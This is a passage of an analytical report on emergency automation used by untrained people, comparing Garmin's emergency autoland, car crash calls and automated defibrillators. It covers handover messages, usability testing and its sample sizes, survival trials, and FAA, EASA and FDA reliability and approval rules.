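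The projects have not settled who is responsible for keeping other aircraft at a safe distance. IFATCA argues that the automatic system has taken over responsibility for its own path, and that controllers should move other traffic without expecting the system to follow instructions. It adds that controllers should not be liable for a system whose behaviour nobody has standardised or trained them to handle. As a controllers' organisation, IFATCA has an interest in limiting their liability, but it is right that nobody can reliably manage an aircraft whose next move they cannot know. Its draft policy calls for automatic systems to follow the same international procedures as pilots.

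### Defibrillators and crash calls

A defibrillator and a crash call also hand an emergency on to professionals, but the information travels differently.

| | Emergency autoland | Crash call | Defibrillator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving professional | Air traffic controller | Emergency call handler | Ambulance crew |
| How the information arrives | Radio broadcasts and a radar code | Data and a voice line | The bystander's account and the device's record |
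| Whom the professional can question | A passenger with a headset, if they share a frequency | Anyone in the vehicle who can answer | The bystander |
| What matters most | What the aircraft will do next | Where the vehicle is and who needs help | What has already happened |
| If the message fails | The aircraft still tries to land, but others may be in its way | Help may not come | The crew can still examine the patient |

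The crash call has the best way of resolving doubt, because the call handler receives the location as data and can ask about everything else over the voice line. Autoland's messages carry much of the same kind of information, but a controller cannot question the system that sends them.

An ambulance crew can see the patient, so they mainly need the history. The defibrillator can record when someone switched it on, which rhythms it detected and how many shocks it gave, but not when the patient collapsed or whether anyone gave CPR before it arrived. The bystander may know both, but might forget to mention them unless the crew asks or the device prompts them. A recording that someone has to download later doesn't help in the first minute, so the device should be able to give a short summary on the spot.

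The defibrillator can stay attached while the crew takes over, and a bystander can continue compressions until a paramedic is ready, so treatment need not stop during the handover.

### What a handover message must contain

The message should give the receiving professional the information they need to make decisions. This includes who or what is in danger and where, what has happened, and what the system will do next and when. It also includes what the system cannot do, what it needs from the professional, and whether they can talk to anyone at the scene.

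Garmin's broadcasts cover much of this, but the wording Franklin gives leaves out the number of people on board, which rescuers will want to know. It also leaves out that the aircraft cannot follow instructions, so a controller who has never encountered the system may waste time giving them.

The message should keep what the system measured separate from what it assumed. A fixed phrase can easily present an assumption as a fact, as when the King Air over Colorado broadcast "pilot incapacitation" although both its pilots were conscious. Other systems could make the same mistake.

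| What the system detected | What someone might assume | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| No response from the pilot | The pilot is unconscious | The pilot is busy or has chosen to leave the system on |
| A press of the autoland button | The pilot has collapsed | Someone pressed it by accident |
| A signal from the crash sensors | Someone is injured | The car hit a speed bump hard |
| A press of the SOS button | There has been a crash | A child is playing with it |
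| No rhythm that needs a shock | The heart is beating | The heart has electrical activity but is not pumping blood |

The professional still needs the likely explanation, because a list of sensor readings would leave them to work it out under pressure. The message can give the evidence first, then the conclusion, worded with "may". Stating what triggered the automation also helps them judge how likely the conclusion is. In a car, a press of the SOS button is much weaker evidence of an emergency than a signal from the crash sensors. On an aircraft, a press of the autoland button suggests that somebody on board is conscious and might be able to talk.

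After a loss of cabin pressure, an autoland message could give the registration, airport and runway, then continue: "Automatic landing in 19 minutes. Aircraft cannot follow instructions and will stop on the runway. Cabin pressure lost. No pilot response for two minutes. Pilot may be incapacitated." The landing information comes before the cause because controllers have to move traffic whatever the cause. Later broadcasts could add less urgent details and should change if the pilot recovers or a passenger reports something new.

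The system also needs a plan for when nobody acknowledges the message. A call handler's voice confirms that a crash call has got through, and the car can try again if the call fails. Emergency autoland cannot recognise a controller's reply, so it must keep repeating its message and continue to the runway as if nobody had heard.

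## Proving that untrained people can use it and that it saves lives

An automated defibrillator can be easy to use and still save hardly anyone, for instance if it is locked in an office when someone collapses in the street. Tests with untrained people show whether they can operate a device, but only studies of real emergencies can show whether it reduces deaths, and those studies are slower and much harder to interpret.

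### Building a test for people with no instruction

In a human factors validation test, people like the intended users operate the finished product in a realistic simulation. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends that participants perform every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. For an AED, these include switching it on, getting the pads onto bare skin and standing clear of the shock. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) explains a newer document, which covers what manufacturers should send to the agency and does not change how they should test.

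Test participants should have the same training as real users, which for a public defibrillator means none. The FDA regards a test as invalid if their training differs. It asks for at least 15 people from each group of users, counts laypeople and health professionals as separate groups, and generally excludes the manufacturer's employees. Recruiters also should not choose only people who are easy to test, because some bystanders will have poor eyesight or hearing, or speak little of the device's language.

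Each participant gets one attempt with an AED, because a bystander would have no chance to practice. The tester does not interfere or ask participants to think aloud, which would change how they behave. If real users would have the manual, it should be within reach, but nobody should tell participants to read it. *Generating reports for human factors design validation results for external cardiac defibrillators* (2014), from the medical-equipment standards body AAMI, suggests that the way a defibrillator works may guide a home user better than any printed material.

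The FDA asks for realistic test conditions but does not require the emergency to be a surprise. Surprise is worth the added difficulty when testing emergency equipment, because someone who has come to try out a defibrillator already knows that there is an emergency and that the defibrillator is what to use. To test an autoland button, a researcher could invite people to rate the seats in a mock-up cabin, then have an actor playing the pilot slump forward. Participants would have to agree beforehand to a stressful event without knowing what it was, and each could take part only once.

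Before the test, the researchers define success for each task. During it, they record errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake that could cause harm but recovers in time. They also treat repeated attempts and visible confusion as warning signs. Speed matters only where it affects the patient, and the FDA gives the AED as an example. Afterwards, the researchers interview participants to find the cause of each problem. Observation and interviews can give different results, since participants may make several errors without noticing, or do everything right and then mention that a label nearly misled them.

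In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. They say the options on the screen confused them, and two participants who made no error say the same. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and nobody makes the mistake. The second test is essential because a change that removes one error can introduce another. A manufacturer has to show that its change works. Promising a clearer manual or more training is not enough, and more training is not an option for untrained users.

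### What 15 people can and cannot reveal

If a share p of users would make a particular error, and participants behave independently, the chance that at least one of n participants makes it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of users who would make the error | Chance of seeing it among 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
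| 1% | 14% | 299 |

A test with 15 people will therefore expose most of the common faults in a design, but it will usually miss an error that one user in a hundred makes. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

The same arithmetic applies to whether a sample includes each kind of user. If 10% of likely users are hard of hearing, a random group of 15 has a 21% chance of including none of them. The manufacturer would then learn nothing about whether hard-of-hearing users can follow the voice prompts, so it is better to recruit them deliberately.

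The FDA's minimum comes partly from a 2003 study by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random samples of 15 found 97% of the known problems on average and never less than 90%, while samples of 5 sometimes found only 55%. But the known problems were only those the 60 people ran into, so these percentages probably leave out any problem that affects one person in 300.

The FDA describes validation testing as mainly qualitative, a way to find and understand design faults, and does not set a maximum error rate. Testing 15 people is reasonable for that purpose, but it is misleading to quote the result as proof that nearly everyone can use the device.

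### Four defibrillators compared

Small groups can still reveal large differences. In *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders*, Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues (2004) assigned 64 volunteers with no AED experience to four AED models, 16 to each. Each volunteer entered a room where a manikin in a shirt and zipped jacket lay on the floor, and had five minutes to deliver a shock.

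| | Philips OnSite | Zoll AED Plus | Cardiac Science Powerheart | Medtronic CR Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the pads on bare skin | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Put the pads too close together or on the same side | 1 of 16 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 13 | 9 of 16 |
| Delivered a shock, in valid trials | 14 of 14 | 7 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 14 of 14 |
| Median time to shock | 99 seconds | 210 seconds | 132 seconds | 93 seconds |

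The ranking depends on whether success means only delivering a shock or also applying the pads correctly. The CR Plus tied for first in shocks delivered and was the fastest, but more than half of its users put the pads where much of the current might bypass the heart. Three of the Powerheart's 12 shocks went through a pad with its plastic liner still on, because small holes in the liner let part of the pad touch the skin. A real patient might have received too little energy from those shocks.

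In 31% of attempts with the CR Plus, the user accidentally pulled the pads' connector out of its socket while trying to open the packet. Everyone in a valid trial still delivered a shock, but a more frightened person might not have noticed the loose connector.

Andre and colleagues credited the OnSite's results to its explicit instructions, pictures that showed both pads together, and sensors that matched the voice instructions to the user's progress. The other models often gave instructions that didn't match what the user was doing. With the two slower models, users lost most of the extra time attaching the pads. Manufacturers can fix these faults, and the tests took place in 2003, so the table is a poor guide to which AED to buy now.

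Philips paid for the study and employed three of its five authors. That is unlikely to explain such large differences, but Philips had an interest in the choice of tasks and competitors.

The volunteers also had an easier job than a real bystander. They were between 35 and 55, understood English well and had no uncorrected sight or hearing problems. The researchers told them that the victim had no pulse, that someone had already called an ambulance, that the AED was on a chair to their left and that they should use it at once. The study therefore tested only how people use an AED once they pick it up, not whether they would recognise a cardiac arrest, find an AED and dare to use it.

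### Schoolchildren and recent approvals

Gundry and colleagues (1999) compared sixth-grade children with ambulance professionals. The children took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock and the paramedics 67, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*. The children had first received a minute of instruction. CBS News' *User-Friendly Defibrillators* reports that it covered how to remove the pads and where to put them, the steps at which many of the adults in Andre's study failed. Gundry's study shows that a minute of well-chosen instruction can help a lot, which is useful for schools, but it doesn't show that a bystander in a station could use an AED without any training.

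Tests for regulators resemble Andre's. Innolitics' *Lifeline/ReviveR DDU-100* (2018) reproduces the FDA's summary for a family of AEDs made by Defibtech. The summary reports four tests, with 31, 15, 17 and 19 untrained people. The share who delivered a shock ranged from 86.7% to 96.8% across the four groups, and the average time to a shock ranged from 69 to 102 seconds. Nobody touched the manikin during a shock, and the 82 participants made four errors with the pads.

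The lower figure matches 13 successes out of 15, and the higher matches 30 out of 31. A result of 13 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. These groups are too small to show whether one model is easier to use than another.

Innolitics' *Avive Automated External Defibrillator (AED) System* (2022) covers a more recent approval. Avive tested 34 trained professionals and 36 untrained laypeople, and split each group evenly between a simulated adult and a simulated child. Afterwards, participants carried out maintenance tasks and answered questions about the instructions. The summary concludes that the device is safe and effective to use, but gives no error counts.

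Those counts would be valuable. The Avive starts in adult mode and has a button for children, and Hansen and colleagues found that many untrained adults never switched such a device to child mode. Avive's test had 18 laypeople treat a simulated child, so it could have shown whether its button worked any better. But the summary does not say how many pressed it, so other manufacturers cannot learn from the result.

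### When training is part of the test

A test with clinicians or pilots measures the product and its training together. If the manufacturer will train every user for a day, the participants get the same training. The FDA then wants a gap of an hour, or sometimes several days, before the test, because people forget what they learned. Participants may also get several attempts with equipment that staff use often, since a nurse's twentieth use matters more than the first.

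Testing people soon after training can make the training look much better than it is. Andre and colleagues describe a study by Meischke and colleagues in which about 17% of older people misplaced the pads just after AED training, but 48% did so three months later.

Professional qualifications don't replace training on the device. In another study that Andre and colleagues cite, 53% of nurses and physiotherapists with no AED training failed to position the pads correctly at first. All of them succeeded after training. The results of a test on "healthcare workers" are therefore hard to apply to any group unless the testers record what the participants already know about the product.

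Tests for trained supervisors also have to include the failures that supervisors are there to catch. A clinician who monitors an infusion pump should face a blocked line and a misleading alarm, and a pilot should face everything a fault would produce in the cockpit. Boeing's simulator test of the MCAS fault left out the other alerts the fault would produce, so it measured how pilots responded to an easier problem. With untrained users, researchers should check that the machine stays safe when people freeze or do something foolish, because nobody present will catch its failures.

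### Survival with public and home defibrillators

HospiMedica's *Defibrillators in Airports Used Effectively* (2002) describes a study by Caffrey and colleagues of AEDs placed a walk of 60 to 90 seconds apart in three Chicago airports. Videos in the waiting areas promoted their use. Over two years, 18 people had cardiac arrests with ventricular fibrillation, and 10 of them were alive with their brain function intact a year later. By comparison, the American Heart Association put survival at 10.4% for all cardiac arrests outside US hospitals in 2015, though that includes rhythms an AED cannot treat.

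Rescuers resuscitated 11 of the 18. In six of those cases the rescuer had no training or experience with AEDs, but three of the six had medical degrees, so only three were untrained in the everyday sense. The study had no comparison group. Airports are also unusually favourable places for resuscitation, because many people are around to see a collapse and a defibrillator is always nearby.

The best evidence that public AEDs save lives comes from a randomised trial whose volunteers were trained. *Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2004), by the Public Access Defibrillation Trial Investigators, covered 993 sites in North America, such as shopping centres and apartment complexes. More than 19,000 volunteers learned CPR, and those at half of the sites also learned to use an on-site AED. Thirty people who had a cardiac arrest at the sites with AEDs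 survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 at the other sites. The relative risk was 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 3.77), so the true benefit could be small or very large. No one received an inappropriate shock.

The investigators compared the number of survivors instead of the survival rate because having AEDs could change how many cardiac arrests were counted without saving anyone. Volunteers with an AED might report more collapses, and the AED's recording makes it easier to confirm a cardiac arrest. But the sites with AEDs ended up with more volunteers, about 11,000 compared with 8,400, so some of the benefit may have come from having more people ready to help.

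The Home AED Trial (Bardy and colleagues, 2008) enrolled 7,001 people who were at increased risk after surviving a heart attack, and randomly assigned half of them to receive an AED at home. Over about three years, 222 of 3,495 people in the AED group died, compared with 228 of 3,506 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial was unlikely to detect a benefit. Of the 450 deaths, 160 were sudden deaths from a disturbed heart rhythm. Of those, 117 happened at home, and someone witnessed only 58 of these, about 29 in each group. If AEDs could have saved a third of those 29 people, the trial would have had to detect roughly 10 fewer deaths out of 228, or about 4%, while its margin of error ranged from a 19% reduction to a 17% increase. The American College of Cardiology (2013) counts only eight resuscitations at home in each group and attributes the low number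 of events partly to good heart medication. NIH's *Automated External Defibrillators and CPR Are Equally Helpful for Sudden Cardiac* (2008) adds that the AEDs worked for some arrests but that people underused them.

The trial is therefore good evidence that buying an AED for every such household would not greatly reduce deaths, but it does not show that the device fails when someone uses it in time.

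### Why a usable device can save few lives

An automated external defibrillator (AED) saves a patient only if the patient has a heart rhythm it can treat, someone else is there, the device is nearby and works, and that person fetches it and uses it correctly. User tests mostly cover correct use, but a patient can die if any of the other conditions isn't met.

In the public-access trial, residential sites made up 16% of all sites but accounted for 55% of the presumed cardiac arrests and only two of the survivors. Someone who collapses at home may be alone or asleep, and an AED in the lobby helps only if another person finds them quickly.

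An AED may go unused even when it is nearby. The trial's sites had trained volunteers and could get an AED to a patient within three minutes. Yet among patients who were shocked after an arrest at an AED site, only 48% received a shock from an AED that didn't belong to the emergency services. The rest had to wait for the emergency services.

Without such a programme, use is much rarer. Cardiovascular Business' *Placement and use of AEDs in communities double survival* covers 13,769 cardiac arrests between December 2005 and May 2007. In about 2% of them, someone applied an AED before the ambulance arrived. That share is probably higher today because AEDs are more common. AED use was associated with nearly double the survival rate, but AEDs tend to be used on people who collapse in public in front of witnesses. These people are more likely to survive anyway, and statistical adjustment may not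 remove all of that advantage.

The example below uses that 2% and assumes, for illustration, that an AED saves an extra 10 of every 100 people it is used on.

| For every 1,000 cardiac arrests | Extra survivors |
|---|---|
| Bystanders use an AED in 20 | 2 |
| The same, after a redesign that eliminates the 10% of uses that had failed | 2.2 |
| The original AED, but bystanders use one in 100 | 10 |

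Once most people can operate the device, improving its interface helps much less than getting it to more patients. An emergency call handler who can direct a caller to the nearest AED may do more good than another year of work on the voice prompts. But if more than half of users fail, as with one of the models in 2003, a redesign could double the number of lives the device saves.

AEDs also have to be present and working when someone needs them. Batteries and pads expire, and thieves took some of the devices in the public-access trial. Sites in that trial averaged one treated cardiac arrest every 7.4 years, so whoever learned to check the AED may have left long before anyone needs it. The device should therefore test itself and make its faults hard to ignore.

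Laws can also make AEDs less available. Alaska protected AED owners from lawsuits only if they met conditions on training, maintenance and registration. Wilson (2015), a state legislator, argued that these requirements discouraged large organisations from providing AEDs, and proposed removing the conditions. Compulsory training seems a poor requirement for a device meant for untrained bystanders, although someone does need to maintain the battery.

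The trial also shows roughly how rarely a particular AED saves a life. The 496 sites with AEDs took part for an average of 21.5 months and had 15 more survivors than the sites without them. That is about one extra survivor for every 59 years of cover at a site, or every 190 years of cover by a single AED. The estimate is rough because the benefit is so uncertain, but it explains why an owner may never see the device save anyone even if it is well worth having.

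### Whether a device for novices can hold experts back

Hospitals have AEDs too, although many of their staff can use a manual defibrillator. *Automated external defibrillators and survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Chan, Krumholz and colleagues, 2010) compared patients on whom staff had used an AED with other patients. According to MDedge, the study covered 11,695 cardiac arrests in 204 US hospitals, and staff used an AED in 39% of the arrests. Survival to discharge was 16.3% with an AED and 19.3% without. After adjustment, AED use was associated with a 15% lower survival rate.

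The difference was concentrated among patients whose rhythm a shock could not correct, who made up 82% of the total. In that group, 10.4% survived with an AED and 15.4% without. Among patients with a shockable rhythm, survival was nearly the same, at 38.4% with an AED and 39.8% without.

People must stop compressions while an AED analyses the rhythm, which may explain this pattern. A patient who cannot benefit from a shock loses compressions and gains nothing from the pause, which a skilled clinician might have kept shorter. Stewart, in *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital*, cites evidence that these pauses also make shocks less effective, and calls hospital AEDs a "medical reversal", a practice that doctors adopted before better evidence counted against it.

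Chan's study was observational, so it cannot prove that the AEDs caused any deaths. Staff may have tended to use AEDs on wards where they found patients later or where the team had less experience. The result held after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and matched patients by hospital unit, but they could not measure everything that affects a resuscitation. Some newer AEDs also need shorter pauses.

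A before-and-after study at a Michigan hospital also found no significant change in survival among patients with a shockable rhythm after the hospital switched to AEDs. According to NEJM Clinician, 29% survived in the year before the switch and 31% in the year after.

How much an AED helps depends largely on who would act without it. In InSight+'s *Hospital heart attack findings a shock* (2010), the cardiologist Peter Thompson argues that critical care areas with well-trained staff do not need AEDs, but he distinguishes them from outlying wards and outpatient areas that the resuscitation team may not reach quickly. A nurse on such a ward who cannot read a heart rhythm is in much the same position as a bystander.

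A device for novices can therefore hinder experts if it makes them follow the steps designed for novices. A defibrillator with a manual mode avoids this, as long as an untrained user cannot enter that mode by accident. The pilots over Colorado had a milder form of this problem with autoland, because they could leave it on or switch it off but not use only part of it.

### Evidence for events as rare as an emergency autoland

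Nobody can run a survival trial of emergency autoland, which has had only one full use in a real emergency. A claim of 95% reliability needs 59 successes in a row to support it. At one emergency a year, that would take 59 years, and Garmin would have changed the software many times by then.

Showing that autoland saves lives takes less evidence than showing that an automated external defibrillator (AED) does. Some people survive cardiac arrest without an AED and many die despite one, so only a comparison group can show what the device adds. An aircraft with nobody able to fly it will almost certainly crash, although a few passengers have landed with help by radio. If autoland lands a plane whose pilot is unconscious, it has therefore very probably saved the people on board. How often it will work remains uncertain.

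Manufacturers can estimate that by testing the parts of the emergency separately.

| Part of the emergency | Possible evidence | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A passenger realises that the pilot is ill and presses the button | Surprise tests in a simulator with untrained people | How real fear changes behaviour |
| The system starts by itself | Tests of each trigger, and records of false activations on ordinary flights | Unusual ways for a pilot to become incapacitated |
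| The aircraft lands | Repeated landings with the final software, and simulated faults | Weather and faults that nobody tried |
| Controllers clear the way | Exercises without advance warning | Busy or poorly equipped airports |
| Everything together | Investigation of every real activation, including brief and mistaken ones | The overall success rate, for many years |

The estimate of how often passengers fail to activate the system will probably be less certain than the estimate of how often the landing fails. If an aircraft made 800 test landings with its final software and all of them succeeded, the failure rate in those conditions would be below about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Garmin's 800 test flights in the M600 do not support that figure, because they included development work. If 15 passengers in a simulator all pressed the button, up to 18% of passengers might still fail to, at the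 same confidence level. Testing 299 passengers without a failure would lower that limit to 1%, whereas another thousand landings would hardly improve the overall estimate. Automatic activation reduces the need for a passenger to act, but it may come too late if the aircraft is already low when the pilot collapses.

Multiplying the success rates of the separate parts gives the rate for the whole emergency only if the parts fail independently, and they may not. A storm can frighten the passengers, make the landing harder and overload the controllers all at once, so some tests should combine these difficulties.

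## Getting approval: how the standards change with the assumed user

Manufacturers usually need a regulator's approval before they can sell an emergency system, and many of the rules assume that a trained person will operate it. If that person may be absent, the regulator has to decide which rules still make sense and how reliable the system must be. The absence of a supervisor is a reason to require more reliability, but if people will almost certainly die without the system, requiring too much can lead to more deaths.

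### Ordinary and emergency autoland under US rules

The FAA's *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) has separate entries for the two kinds of autoland. The list covers features that may need special attention when a manufacturer seeks approval for a small aircraft.

Item A-0313 is ordinary autoland in an aircraft with a pilot. For older designs, the FAA may base its requirements on a rule written for airliners. After the equipment is approved, operators generally also need a pilot training and maintenance programme before they can use it.

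The airliner rule dates from 2006 and covers autopilots, automatic thrust and the displays that guide a pilot's steering. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) describes the purpose of these systems as assisting the crew. The FAA revised its requirements after accidents in which crews had trouble working with the automation. In one, at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the crew and the autopilot of an Airbus A300 took conflicting actions, and 264 people died. The new rule therefore dealt with problems such as confusing mode changes and sudden movements when the autopilot disengages. These protections help a pilot take over but do little for a passenger, who needs the autopilot to stay on.

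Item A-0314 is autoland for emergencies only. The FAA warns manufacturers not to confuse it with "normal" autoland, and accepts that parts of it may not comply with "pilot-centric" rules. Where they don't, the manufacturer can ask for an equivalent level of safety finding, a ruling that a design does not literally comply with a rule but compensates for it.

For example, one rule for small aircraft requires an unobstructed path to the emergency exits. The FAA has sometimes allowed a seat in that path if people can push its back out of the way without doing anything else. This still meets the rule's purpose of letting everyone get out.

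For emergency autoland, the manufacturer first defines what the system is meant to do and how serious each failure would be. It then identifies the rules that the design cannot meet and the features that compensate. For example, if a rule relies on the pilot to respond to a warning, the manufacturer might argue that an automatic response, with a spoken explanation for the passengers, gives the same protection. The FAA decides on each installation separately, so approval for one type of aircraft does not guarantee approval for another.

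For designs under the newer rules, known as amendment 23-64, the manufacturer shows compliance using a method the FAA has already accepted and does not need an equivalent level of safety finding. According to the FAA (2025), the amendment kept the earlier level of safety except for icing and loss of control, where it raised the standard, and unusual designs may still need their own method. Under these rules too, the manufacturer has to show what replaces the pilot.

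### How reliable an airliner's autoland has to be

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2022), sets different reliability requirements for two types of airline autoland. A "fail-passive" system may stop working during a landing, but the failure must not significantly disturb the aircraft's path, and the pilots then take over. A "fail-operational" system can lose one part and still complete the landing.

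A fail-passive system may lose the ability to land the aircraft in no more than 1 in 1,000 approaches, counting only failures below the decision height, by which the pilots must have decided whether to continue. Fail-operational systems must meet a much stricter standard, under which losing this ability entirely close to the ground must be "extremely remote".

EASA accepts a failure rate of one in 1,000 because pilots can land by hand or go around. The same rate would be alarming if nobody could fly the aircraft. EASA requires manufacturers to demonstrate both manoeuvres. A manual go-around must be safe from any point down to touchdown without "exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength". Manufacturers typically fly about 10 go-arounds to show this, with simulator tests where necessary. The number of manual landings they have to demonstrate depends on how likely the automation is to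 fail.

EASA also limits how often a working system may land badly. On average, the aircraft may touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway in no more than one landing in a million. The same limit applies to landings with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline. The limit is one in 10 million for landings in which a wingtip, engine or propeller hits the ground before the wheels.

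Manufacturers typically make about 100 test landings, not 10 million, and use them to check a simulation, which they then run under many combinations of wind, weight and signal error. By themselves, 100 successful landings would show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%, so the result depends on whether the simulation includes the conditions that cause real failures.

### Why emergency autoland can be less reliable

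A simple formula shows what a supervisor contributes:

Chance of harm per use = failure rate × chance that nobody catches the failure

Suppose an airliner's autoland fails on one in 1,000 approaches, and the pilots fail to rescue the aircraft in one in 1,000 of those failures. The chance of a crash is then one in a million per approach. With only a passenger aboard, nobody catches the failure, so the chance is one in 1,000. The system would have to be 1,000 times more reliable to be as safe as it was with pilots.

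Phil Straub, the head of Garmin's aviation division, told the aviation news outlet The Air Current that the company certified Emergency Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the most capable airline systems. Those systems need two or three sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment. Airliners also have a target of no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Straub argued that meeting all these requirements would have put autoland out of reach for many small aircraft, and that the situation is already "post-catastrophic" when nobody aboard can fly.

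The argument is sound within limits, because the system should be compared with what would happen without it. If 95% of aircraft with an incapacitated pilot would crash, a system that fails on 1% of landings prevents nearly all of those crashes. The argument is weaker when the pilot is ill but can still fly. If that pilot would crash on 5% of landings, the same system still helps, but one that failed on 10% would lead to more crashes.

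Autoland can also take over when nothing is wrong with the pilot. The table applies the formula to 10 million flights by aircraft equipped with autoland. It assumes that one flight in a million has nobody able to fly and that one in 10,000 has a false activation. It also assumes that a healthy pilot crashes on one in a million hand-flown landings and rescues the aircraft from 90% of autoland's failures. All the numbers are illustrative.

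| Who is at the controls | Landings by the system | Crashes without the system | Crashes if it fails once in 100 landings | Crashes if it fails once in 100,000 landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody able to fly | 10 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| A healthy pilot, after a false activation | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| A healthy pilot who chooses to use it, on one flight in ten | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |

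In real emergencies, the less reliable system prevents 9.4 crashes and the more reliable one prevents 9.5. If the more reliable system cost so much that only half as many owners bought it, it would prevent fewer than five crashes. Garmin has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it.

With the less reliable system, false activations cause ten times as many crashes as failures in real emergencies do, because they are much more common. Reducing false activations, or making them easier for a pilot to cancel, would therefore save more lives than improving the landing.

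Routine use would be disastrous with the less reliable system. Even with the more reliable one, it would only match the pilots' own record, which is a good reason to prohibit it. The Air Current quotes the flight manual supplement for the King Air B200, which limits autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and prohibits its use in normal operations. The FAA told the outlet that a partially incapacitated pilot may also use autoland. A Garmin spokeswoman told Aerospace America that a system for routine landings would be "much tougher" to certify.

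The Colorado landing fell between these cases. The pilots were conscious but had an emergency, and their company cited a captain's authority to break any rule as far as an emergency requires. According to The Air Current, the FAA is investigating the deployment, and Straub said Garmin was learning from it.

The outlet compares autoland with the whole-aircraft parachute made by Cirrus. Pilots have sometimes used the parachute when they might have been able to land, and its use has become normal. By the manufacturer's count, it has saved 270 lives. If autoland becomes normal in the same way, more of its landings will have a capable pilot on board, and the assumption behind its lower reliability will hold less often.

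These pilots may also be poor supervisors. The King Air supplement describes autoland only in general terms and does not mention that the system cannot go around. The Air Current could not establish whether any operator has formal training for it. A pilot who expects the aircraft to climb away from a blocked runway may wait too long to take over, so the 90% rescue rate in the table could be too high.

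Outsiders cannot check how much reliability the regulators gave up. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would tell The Air Current which requirements they had relaxed. In March 2026, six years after the first certification, the FAA's policy on emergency autoland was still a draft. A published target for each type of failure would let other manufacturers and the people who fly in these aircraft judge whether the compromise is reasonable.

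The accuracy goals for AEDs follow the same logic as the table. They are strictest for normal heart rhythms, because a mistaken shock would harm someone who was not dying.

### Why automated defibrillators face stricter rules than manual ones

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes. Class I devices only have to meet general rules, while class II devices also have to meet special requirements for their type. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is safe and effective. Many class II devices take an easier route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

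AEDs were in class III for years, but a legal exception for older types of device let manufacturers use the 510(k) route. The FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) ended that exception. Several commenters on the proposal pointed out that manual defibrillators were in class II. The FDA acknowledged that AEDs and manual defibrillators can share hardware and software and still go through different reviews.

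The FDA required premarket approval for AEDs mainly because they support or sustain life and had a record of design and manufacturing problems. ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016) reports that the agency received about 72,000 adverse event reports about AEDs between January 2005 and September 2014, and that manufacturers began more than 100 recalls. According to the FDA, the recalls after January 2011 alone affected more than 2 million devices. The most common causes were poor control of design, of purchased parts and of the inspection of those parts on arrival.

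Under the 510(k) route, the agency had little power to prevent such faults. It generally did not inspect factories before clearing a device, and it usually could not refuse clearance over a factory's violations of manufacturing rules. Manufacturers also did not have to report many of the design and production changes that later led to recalls. Under premarket approval, they have to describe their manufacturing methods and submit any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

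The number of reports is a poor measure of how often AEDs fail, partly because the FDA, as it acknowledged, typically does not know how many devices are in use. Two commenters also said that most of the reports came from failed self-tests, not from rescues. A failed self-test can be a good result if someone sees the warning and replaces the battery. The FDA replied that some of these failures revealed serious quality problems that could leave a device unusable when needed. By the formula above, the self-test catches a failure only if somebody responds to it.

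This does not establish that the assumed user was the reason for the stricter class. If it had been, the FDA could have put AEDs for professionals in class II. One commenter proposed this, arguing that trained users are more likely to notice a malfunction and have other ways to treat the patient. The FDA refused, saying that approval was warranted "regardless of the intended user".

A clinician's defibrillator is an even better test, because the user stays the same. A defibrillator with only a manual mode is in class II, but it needs premarket approval if the manufacturer adds an automated mode. The standard therefore depends on whether the machine interprets the heart rhythm, not on whether it supports life, since a manual defibrillator does that too.

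The manufacturing record only partly explains why AEDs received stricter treatment than manual defibrillators. Two comments noted that the two types often use accessories of identical design, so a faulty batch of pads could fail on either. The FDA would have needed to compare the failure rates of the two types to show that the record justified treating AEDs more strictly, but the order contains no such comparison. The recalls are a good reason not to relax the rules for AEDs, but they don't establish whether manual defibrillators should face the same rules.

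The assumed user still affects what a manufacturer has to submit. The FDA wants separate applications for lay and professional models because their labelling and user requirements differ. Tests with untrained people matter in these applications. The assumed user is also indirectly connected with the class, since untrained people can use a defibrillator only because it analyses heart rhythm automatically.

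Some commenters warned that premarket approval would raise prices and make AEDs scarcer, which could lead to deaths. The FDA expected supply to keep up with demand, but it phased in the requirement in case it did not. Manufacturers that gave notice within 90 days had 18 months to apply for approval of existing models, and the agency allowed five years for necessary accessories such as pads and batteries. Without the extra time for accessories, owners of older AEDs might have been unable to replace a battery.

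### Software that advises clinicians or patients

The US exemption for medical software that advises health professionals does not cover software for patients. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption twice in January 2026, first to replace a 2022 version (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026) and again on January 29.

Exempt software must advise a professional who can review the basis for its recommendations. It must also work from medical information, such as symptoms or a patient's records, and must not analyse medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of a heart.

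So that the professional can review the software's recommendations, the FDA advises providing a plain-language account of how the software works, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected information about the patient, which the clinician can use to decide whether a recommendation suits that patient.

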